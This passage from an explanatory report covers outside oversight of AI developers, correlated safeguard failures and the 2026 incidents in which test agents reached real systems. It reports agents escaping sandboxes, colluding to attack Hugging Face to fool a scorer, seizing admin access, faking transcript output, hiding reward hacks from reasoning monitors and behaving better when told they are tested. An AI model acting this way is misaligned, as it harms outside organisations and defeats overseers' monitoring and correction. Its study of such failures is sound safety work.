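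The interviews help explain how this might happen. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which is sensible because someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

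Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to say when a redaction affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

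Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on the matter. This is arguably a bigger loss than the redactions, because METR saw the redacted evidence.

### Two versions of the August risk report

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

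METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism is fair, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates. The public wording made it sound as if the factor was clearly below two, when the evidence was almost evenly balanced on whether it was.

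The wording mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR had found problems with an earlier report too. Anthropic concluded in February that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate. A staff survey had a small sample and vague questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

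These reviews show what an assessor can add by reading the private records. Without the reviews, few outsiders would have known that the August report had a more cautious version. Anthropic let METR publish the comparison.

### How independent is METR?

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and is too close to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many METR staff would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants.

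The objection about authority is the strongest. Anthropic can end METR's access if it dislikes the findings, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors for that reason. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the assessment team, who declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

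METR's record so far makes the charge that it is too close to the developers it assesses less convincing. It has publicly faulted two of Anthropic's risk reports and pointed out the redactions in its own assessment. It doesn't take payment for these assessments. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, which should help with the staffing problem. Still, readers can't know which criticisms METR softened or never made.

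### Whistleblowers

Employees can know what is in a company's private records without asking its permission. A whistleblower could reveal that a risk report left something out, that managers overruled a safety team, or that the company dropped a promised test. Outside assessors might miss any of these because they mostly learn what they think to ask about.

Whistleblowing is much less systematic than an assessment, because it depends on an employee noticing a problem and being willing to risk their career to report it. That employee may know only part of what happened, and outsiders may struggle to check the account without the company's internal documents. The company can fire whistleblowers or cut off their access, though California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against the employees it covers. Tighter security also makes whistleblowing harder. If a developer divides its research among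 teams so that no one can leak all of it, fewer employees will know enough to recognise a serious problem.

### The risks of letting outsiders in

Every outsider with access is another route for an attacker. Hurel and colleagues, whose study the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published with Google's support, consulted 39 experts about this problem. They identified seven risks from outside evaluation:

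- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

The study compares these risks across six types of access, from sending a model queries to using the developer's computing systems. It recommends matching the protection to the access, for instance by giving evaluators only the access a test requires and ending it on a fixed date. Google has an interest in limiting what outsiders see, but the authors don't use the risks to argue against outside testing. They think developers restrict access partly because there is no agreed way to secure it.

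Attackers target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that someone stole one of its API keys for public models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. It called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

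Having evaluators work on Anthropic's hardware should reduce this risk, because a smaller amount of sensitive material has to leave the company. It also makes them more dependent on Anthropic, which can see and switch off the machines they use.

### Traces on other people's systems

Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, needed no access to a developer's systems for its investigations in September 2026. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied the public records of a service that scans websites for security threats. They found tens of thousands of requests that appeared to come from AI agents using the service to get around limits on their internet access. On three occasions, the agents had tried to hack the site whose data they wanted. The agents' tasks seem to have been ordinary searches for information,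 unrelated to cybersecurity.

To work out whose agents they were, the researchers compared the targets, tactics and timing with those of a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own. A second investigation by Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, added records from a Portuguese web archive. The strength of the evidence varies a great deal:

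| Activity | Evidence about its source | How sure the researchers are |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on the Data USA website and an Australian government health site, May and June 2026 | Shares targets, tactics and timing with the confirmed OpenAI agents | They link both directly to those agents |
| Attempt on a University of New Mexico library, May 2026 | Similar behaviour in the same period | They don't claim the same direct link |
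| Requests for theme-park and Thai government statistics, November 2025 | Similar purpose and some of the same sources | Weaker evidence, and less confidence that these were the same agents |
| Attempts on Library and Archives Canada, May and June 2026 | Tactics resemble OpenAI's agents in a similar period | They "do not confidently attribute" them to OpenAI |

The researchers have firmer evidence of agent activity from 6 March 2026 onwards, about two months before the earliest previously reported activity. They think the agents may have learned this behaviour over one or more training runs, but say the evidence doesn't prove it.

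Outsiders can combine several weak clues to form stronger evidence, as a case involving the US Department of Education shows. On 17 June, agents sent the department's website more than 200,000 requests, including one crude hacking attempt that failed. More than 10,000 requests carried a label beginning with "oai", which is weak evidence by itself because anyone could have typed it. But nearly all of the labelled requests matched the data needed to answer one question in a public test of web-searching agents, which suggests someone was training or testing an agent. OpenAI separately confirmed that its agents had interacted with other US government sites in unexpected ways.

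None of the hacking attempts in the first investigation appears to have succeeded, but the researchers can't rule out that some did, because they saw only public records and the agents may have used other routes. They also couldn't see the agents' reasoning, which would have helped explain what the agents were trying to do. In a later case listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, agents seem to have searched historical newspapers, but the model and its operator remain unknown.

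A developer can't delete another organisation's archive, so this evidence is independent of the developer in a way that evidence from the other channels is not. It can also prompt disclosure. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Google confirmed three break-ins by its Gemini model only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. The start-up Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its systems before OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. But outside evidence often arrives late. Cable and colleagues informed the Department of Education more than three months after the attempt on its site. This evidence may also become scarcer, since METR warns that AI systems are starting to cover up signs of misbehaviour.

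### Records of computing power

Training a frontier model takes so many chips that the company supplying them could provide useful evidence about it. A provider that rents out computers knows how many chips a customer used and for how long. If a customer runs 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, in about 29 days. The provider could therefore tell a regulator that the customer could have crossed the threshold, without looking at any of the customer's data.

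The bill wouldn't prove that the customer had trained a model, because the chips might have spent the month answering users' requests. Patterns in electricity use and network traffic could help distinguish training from answering requests. A customer could still hide some work by spreading it across several providers, and there is no outside provider to ask about a developer with its own data centres, such as Google. Providers may also be reluctant to report a valuable customer. Amazon and Google both rent computers to Anthropic and have invested in it.

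Monitoring built into the chips could let outsiders check more, including how a model was trained. In one proposed scheme, the chips would record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights at intervals during training. The developer would save the weights each time and later declare how it had trained the model. An inspector could then rerun a few randomly chosen segments of the training and check that each led from one recorded state to the next. Matching results would be good evidence that the declared training took place, but the inspector would also need a reliable count of the developer's chips to rule out a secret second run.

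A simpler proposal is to check where a chip is by timing its replies to a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This could help detect smuggled chips, though it wouldn't reveal what they were computing.

Billing records already exist, but inspectors can't yet use the chips themselves to verify a frontier training run. The chips would have to resist tampering by the developer that owns them, and according to the SL5 Task Force, current chips aren't secure enough. Even a perfect system would only confirm how much computation a developer had used and perhaps which model it had trained, so someone would still have to test whether the model was safe.

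### Which secrets are worth keeping

Secrecy is easiest to defend when the information is dangerous. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one. That is a good reason to keep the account from the public, but not from a government laboratory that already handles such material.

Details of security weaknesses also need to stay secret, at least until the company has fixed them. In a three-week exercise, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this. Once a company has fixed a weakness, it has much less reason to hide it, and outsiders have good reason to ask for proof of the fix.

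Redactions that protect trade secrets are harder to judge. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's November assessment harder to check. He thought the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their own research. Withholding them may also be safer, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could make a dangerous race worse. But the same details would help the public judge how dangerous the race already is, and the company choosing what to withhold has a financial interest in that judgment.

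Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies could then learn from one another's safety methods, and scientists with no stake in those companies could help set standards. Readers could also tell a thorough evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. She worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident and thought a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. Readers of the November assessment can't do that, because they have its conclusion but not most of the best evidence.

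A second team could partly remedy this by examining the same redacted material and reaching its own conclusion. That would test METR's judgement without revealing anything to competitors. Anthropic is already working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and has begun discussions with several more. But extra evaluators would help here only if they saw the same evidence as METR and could publish any disagreement.

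## Does adding layers multiply the protection?

Adding layers multiplies the protection only if the layers fail independently, and the layers around AI models often don't. An extra layer still helps whenever it stops something the others miss. But if the layers share a weakness, the chance that they all fail can be many times higher than the product of their separate failure rates.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

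Suppose that three layers each fail to stop 10% of dangerous events, and that harm follows only if all three fail. If they fail independently, all three fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. Three mediocre layers then protect as well as one layer that stops 99.9% of dangerous events. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

The result changes if a common-cause failure, a single event that defeats all three layers, occurs in 2% of cases. Each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, so testing the layers separately would not reveal the difference. In the other 98% of cases, the layers fail independently, each with a probability *q* that satisfies 0.02 + 0.98*q* = 0.10, so *q* is about 0.082. The chance that all three fail is 0.02 + 0.98*q*³, or about 2.05%, roughly twenty times the earlier figure.

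Making each layer more reliable barely lowers the chance of joint failure if the common cause remains. If the developer halves each layer's failure rate to 5%, the equation becomes 0.02 + 0.98*q* = 0.05, and *q* falls to about 0.031. The chance of joint failure is still about 2.0%. If the layers were independent, the same improvement would have cut it to an eighth.

| Situation | Each layer fails | All layers fail |
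|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 10% | 0.1% |
| Three layers and a 2% common cause | 10% | 2.05% |
| The same, with better layers | 5% | 2.00% |
| The same, with a fourth layer instead | 10% | 2.00% |
| Three layers and a 1% common cause | 10% | 1.07% |

The last row suggests that effort should go toward reducing the common cause, since halving it nearly halves the risk, while adding a new layer exposed to the same cause removes almost none.

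In reliability engineering, the "beta factor" is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. It is 20% in the original example (2 of every 10 failures) and rises to 40% once the developer has improved the layers. As a developer fixes the ordinary faults, the shared ones make up more of what is left.

### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

In October 2025, Dung and Mai asked in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* how much this problem affects alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model behave as its developer intends. They chose seven techniques and seven "failure modes", meaning conditions under which a technique has a real chance of failing. For each of the 49 combinations, they used arguments and published results to judge whether the condition would undermine the technique. They ran no experiments of their own.

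The seven conditions are:

- a cost so high that developers skip the technique
- very high or suddenly rising AI capabilities
- a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour
- collusion between models
- narrow training that makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas
- tasks where checking an answer is about as hard as producing it
- good behaviour in training that doesn't carry over to new situations

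| Technique | How it works | Failure modes, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the kinds they rate highly | 5 |
| AI feedback | A model rates the answers against written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides and a human picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
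| Representation engineering | Developers find internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty, and adjust it | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains things and answers questions but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into parts for weaker models, then train a stronger one on the results | 2 |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way developers already train models. But they share five failure modes, all except cost and collusion, so a developer that used all three would have much less protection than the number of techniques suggests. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these problems but are so expensive, or would perform so much worse, that Dung and Mai doubt private companies would adopt them. Debate and representation engineering complement each other best because they share only one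 failure mode, good behaviour that doesn't carry over, though nobody knows whether debate would work in a frontier model.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of their verdicts are shaky. For example, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their summary table lists it as prone to neither. The count of failure modes also leaves out how likely each one is. Two techniques could both be vulnerable to a sudden jump in capabilities and still fail on different occasions.

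A bigger limit on what the study shows about layered control is that all seven techniques shape the model. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring, safety tests and governance, which they consider promising because these measures work differently. The results therefore give reason for caution about relying on several kinds of training, but they don't show whether a developer's security or a regulator would fail at the same time as the training.

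*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tempers this warning by pointing out that correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer without eliminating it. If two layers fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their failures have correlation *ρ*, both fail with probability *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). For two layers that each fail 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.4, this is 4.6%, which is far worse than the 1% for independent layers but less than half the failure rate of one layer alone.

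Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, also defend multiplying the layers' miss rates as a starting point, because setting out the calculation shows which attacks face only one control and which face none. They say it breaks down, for example, when the filter on requests can't parse a language, because the filter on answers probably can't parse it either. A company in India therefore can't just multiply miss rates measured in English.

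### How much real safeguards overlap

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap for one common kind of safeguard, which checks each action an agent proposes before the action runs. The test ran five checks on 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which they should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 rules that look for fixed patterns in the text. The other four were "judges", AI models that read the action and decide whether to allow it.

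Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If they had failed independently, about 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both. In fact 5.2% did, nearly five times as many. The rules alone missed more than either judge, 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if the two had failed independently.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. Three independent layers score 3. By this measure, any two judges scored about 1.2 to 1.4, and all four together scored about 1.65. The rules plus one judge scored about 1.9 to 2.1. These figures count an action that a judge referred to a human as missed, and some of the comparisons change if it counts as caught.

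The same formula gives a score of 1.7 for the illustrative layers with the 2% common cause. After the developer halves each layer's failure rate, the score drops to 1.3, because almost all the remaining failures are shared.

Using judges from different companies, the obvious remedy, did little. Pairs with a judge from another vendor and reliable records scored about the same as pairs from one vendor. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar result for software. Knight and Leveson had people write the same program separately and found that the versions tended to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found that the programs shared a substantial number of failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models' errors become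 more alike as the models improve. If that continues, using one AI model to check another may add less protection with each generation.

Some cases are hard for every judge, which explains some of the excess joint failures. Yang estimates that share at 32% to 62%, depending on the method, a range too wide to identify what else contributes.

A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much protection it added. An extra pack of rules for cloud computing cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that three judges together had missed. Independence isn't enough either, because even a fully independent check that misses half of all dangerous actions lets through about half of what the other layer misses. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions on a set of cases mostly outside the subjects they covered.

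### Layers that depend on each other

Two layers back each other up if either can prevent the harm alone. One layer depends on another if it works only while the other does. If two layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail at once 1% of the time. If the second fails whenever the first does, both fail at once 10% of the time, and the second adds no protection.

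Built-in constraints depend on developer-side security in this way, because a thief who has the weights can remove most of them.

Developer security also depends partly on built-in constraints, since a badly trained AI agent inside the developer's network is a kind of insider threat. The AI model that monitors the agent may also be closely related to it and miss the same problems.

External oversight depends on the developer to supply information and to carry out regulators' orders. A developer can't report an incident that its own monitoring missed, and it may also fail to publish what it has promised. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and limits, despite promising governments such disclosures. Google said it had tested the model before release, but outsiders had no model card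 to check that against. Deployers also depend on the developer. Darapaneni and her co-authors note that a European deployer's compliance file cites documents that the model's developer has to supply.

The layers therefore depend mostly on the developer. If its security fails, the built-in constraints may fail too, and if its monitoring fails, regulators may never hear about the problem.

The layers back each other up against misuse by a paying customer, but most of the protection against theft of the model's weights comes from one layer.

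Outside testing ought to reduce the dependence on developers' reports, but outside tests and company tests can both fail if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, given a task with a tempting way to cheat, cheated in 34% of runs. That fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

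peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. Telling a model that it is in a test is also different from the model working this out. But a model that behaves better whenever it detects a test could pass the developer's tests, a government institute's and a private evaluator's. Three clean reports would then be little better than one. Monitoring real use would be a more independent check, because it doesn't rely on a test looking real.

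### Attackers who look for the gaps

Like the Swiss cheese model, the arithmetic so far treats joint failure as bad luck, but an attacker looks for it on purpose.

If 0.1% of possible harmful requests get past all three of the independent layers, someone who tries requests at random has a 63% chance of finding one that works within 1,000 tries and a 95% chance within 3,000. Once they find one, they can send it as often as they like until the developer notices. The 0.1% figure is therefore useful for estimating how long the search takes, but it is a poor guide to how much harm follows.

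A real attacker would probably need fewer tries. If an error message reveals which safeguard blocked a request, the attacker may be able to work on the safeguards one at a time. The attacker may also not have to wait for the common cause that defeated all three layers in the earlier example, which occurred 2% of the time. If that cause is a request in a language that none of the filters handles well, an attacker can make it happen every time.

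The attacker can also take a route with fewer layers, such as the bribed employee RAND describes, so the weakest route matters more than the average one.

Yang's results don't cover such attackers, because nobody in the experiment adapted the dangerous actions to defeat the checks. Someone who knew the 174 rules could write an action that matched none of them. Yang warns deployers not to treat a score near 2 as protection against attacks on weaknesses the layers share.

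Layers still help against attackers if somebody watches the failed attempts, because each attempt then risks getting the attacker caught. Suppose each blocked request carries a 1% chance that the developer closes the account. An attacker who needs 1,000 attempts has about a 0.004% chance of making them all from one account. Opening many accounts improves the attacker's odds, but it costs money and gives staff another pattern to notice.

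### When one safeguard blinds another

A developer can also create a shared weakness while trying to strengthen a safeguard. During training, a model sometimes earns a high score without doing the task properly, such as by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The developer can penalise these shortcuts, and a monitor can check the model's written reasoning for signs of them.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026).

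The model got worse during training, even though its reasoning suggested that the training was working. Over the same period, the maximum share of shortcuts that a monitor could have caught from the reasoning alone fell from 88.8% to 63.6%.

This was a small run, and Google didn't use it for any model it sells. But the penalty was probably responsible, because open mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without that pressure on the reasoning. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

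That policy keeps the monitor's evidence separate from the training, but the developer has to leave undesirable reasoning alone, even when it could easily train the model to stop writing it. The policy also can't guarantee that the reasoning is honest. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its written reasoning better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet. A monitor may therefore be weaker than its developer thinks even without such an accident.

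### Making layers more independent

Yang's results suggest that developers should combine safeguards that work in different ways before they add more of the same kind. A crude fixed rule can catch what several AI judges miss. A physical limit, such as a missing network connection, doesn't depend on anyone interpreting a request correctly. Dung and Mai similarly recommend prioritising research on techniques with unusual failure modes, even over techniques that fail less often but in the usual ways.

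The layers also need to rely on separate evidence. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and one that reads a network log can both miss an attack, but the agent would have to mislead them in different ways. The log is most useful if the agent can't edit it and the developer doesn't train the model on the monitor's verdicts. A regulator is more independent when it can run its own tests or get records from someone other than the developer.

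When several companies use the same testing vendor, a failure by that vendor can also affect all of them, much as a model's misleading reasoning can affect every monitor that relies on it.

To measure the overlap, a developer can run every safeguard on the same dangerous test cases, including cases an earlier safeguard would normally have blocked, and record each result. The developer can then compare the number of joint failures with the number expected from multiplying the individual failure rates. In the illustrative example, 1,000 cases would produce about one joint failure if the layers were independent and about 20 with the common cause, so even a modest test would reveal the overlap. The developer also needs to test the complete system, because some safeguards alter a request before passing it on.

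Testing whether layers fail independently gets harder as the layers improve. If three independent layers each failed 1% of the time, all three would fail together about once in a million cases, and a developer would need millions of realistic cases to confirm that rate. Yang faced a milder version of this problem. The rules and the judges showed no detectable overlap, but 560 dangerous actions were too few to establish that the two layers were independent.

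No one can put a regulator or a security team through thousands of test cases, but a company can run drills. An authorised tester could switch off one alarm and try to move a harmless file the size of the model's weights out of the network, to see whether another alarm goes off. A company could plant a fake incident in its records and check whether its outside assessors notice. After a real incident, investigators can list every layer that failed and check whether any failures share a cause. If they do, the company should fix that cause before adding another layer that the same cause would defeat.

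## Why did the layers fail in the 2026 test incidents?

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had broken into real companies' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had switched off most of the attached safeguards to find out what the models could do, and in most cases relied on a sandbox to keep the models away from real targets. When the sandbox failed, the models' training didn't reliably stop them, and the developers learned of the break-ins days or months later.

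### How the models reached real systems

| Route to the internet | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| Someone left a connection open by mistake | Anthropic's four incidents, in a testing vendor's environments |
| The models exploited software flaws that nobody knew about | OpenAI's tests, which led to the break-in at Hugging Face |
| The testers provided internet access on purpose | UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 |

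Checking the network settings would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but it wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents broke out of a sandbox that had no direct internet access.

The UK AI Security Institute reported its incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while running without its cyber safeguards. No sandbox separated the model from real targets, so only its training and the testers' supervision could have stopped these actions. Anthropic plans to assess this case separately from its own four incidents.

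Other developers had similar incidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) covers one at Meta, and Google has confirmed three break-ins by Gemini. METR, which runs similar tests, found no evidence in an initial scan of its own evaluations that agents had hacked anyone.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. The test gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent has to exploit. To prove it has succeeded, the agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data.

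The agents worked in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access. They still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these through a shared internal service. That service became both their way out and their way of talking to one another. OpenAI gives this sequence of events in its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
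| May | Left notes for one another in the shared service during training, and by 26 May used it to reach the internet | An internal team saw some of this at around that time |
| 26 June to 4 July | Took administrator control of the service and eventually overloaded it | An alert on 27 June led staff to the test, but the on-call team advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 5 to 7 July | | Found the break-in, rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests |
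| 8 to 13 July | Found new flaws, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 16 to 17 July | | Learned that Hugging Face had announced an attack, and asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19 to 21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own research systems | Received an alert on 19 July, made the connection on 20 July and went public on 21 July |

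OpenAI had several chances to stop this. It acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. The alert that led to the discovery concerned activity against OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face had already detected and disclosed the intrusion, but didn't know which model had carried it out.

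The clean-up in July was also incomplete. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared service, and used them to regain administrator access.

OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use with safeguards on, also took part.

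### What the agents were trying to do

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 of the server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

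The incidents began with tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way around the task.

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. They found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check.

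Hiding the answers more carefully wouldn't remove the motive that Wijk and colleagues describe. Fixing or removing the impossible tasks would help prevent such incidents under either explanation.

The agents' trained constraints offered very little protection. In their written reasoning, agents often acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but they joined because it might help the group. Of the 533 agents already exchanging messages when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part, though at least one refused.

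OpenAI found that training had made this behaviour worse. Cheating became more common during the training runs for the main model, and in at least one run, so did probing systems outside the task. Training rewarded some of this behaviour. In one case, an agent copied the hidden program it was supposed to recreate, and this was scored as a success. A flawed training task can therefore weaken the trained constraints and also teach a model to look for holes in its sandbox, so the same flaw can cause two layers to fail.

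The agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked output in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of it in what looked like small tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the transcripts and the logs are different records. Wijk and colleagues warn that they could have missed more skilful tampering.

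### How independent was the inquiry?

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day that the outside investigators published a 91-page analysis. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but they report that any removals important to their conclusions are noted in the text.

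The biggest limitation is that OpenAI and the investigators agreed to exclude the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's response, and the earlier incidents in training from the inquiry. The account of who noticed what, and when, therefore comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

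A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has in crash investigations, and suggested making such inquiries compulsory for severe incidents. METR has itself called for companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

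### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began the search on 23 July and found three incidents the next day. Anthropic notified the affected organisations from 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It found a fourth incident in August.

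| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke its assigned target by accident, tried eight times to abandon the task, then broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's information | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and took user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
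| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked login details to enter a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Lost its assigned target when the machine shut down, then broke into a real company's systems | Simulated, until it recognised the company and stopped |

All four incidents took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it available. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. As at OpenAI, the cyber classifiers were off, though the models had been through their normal safety training.

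The open connections were a common-cause failure. They exposed four models to the same danger. Neither company knew about them until July, although the Opus 4.6 incident happened in January. Switching models or repeating the same tests added no protection while the network settings stayed the same.

Nobody was watching closely enough to intervene, even though each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed either. The quickest response came from PyPI, the public software repository where Mythos 5 published its package. PyPI's automatic security system removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it.

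Anthropic's first search used an AI agent to look through 141,006 test runs and missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. The company found those transcripts while gathering material for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. According to Anthropic, the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

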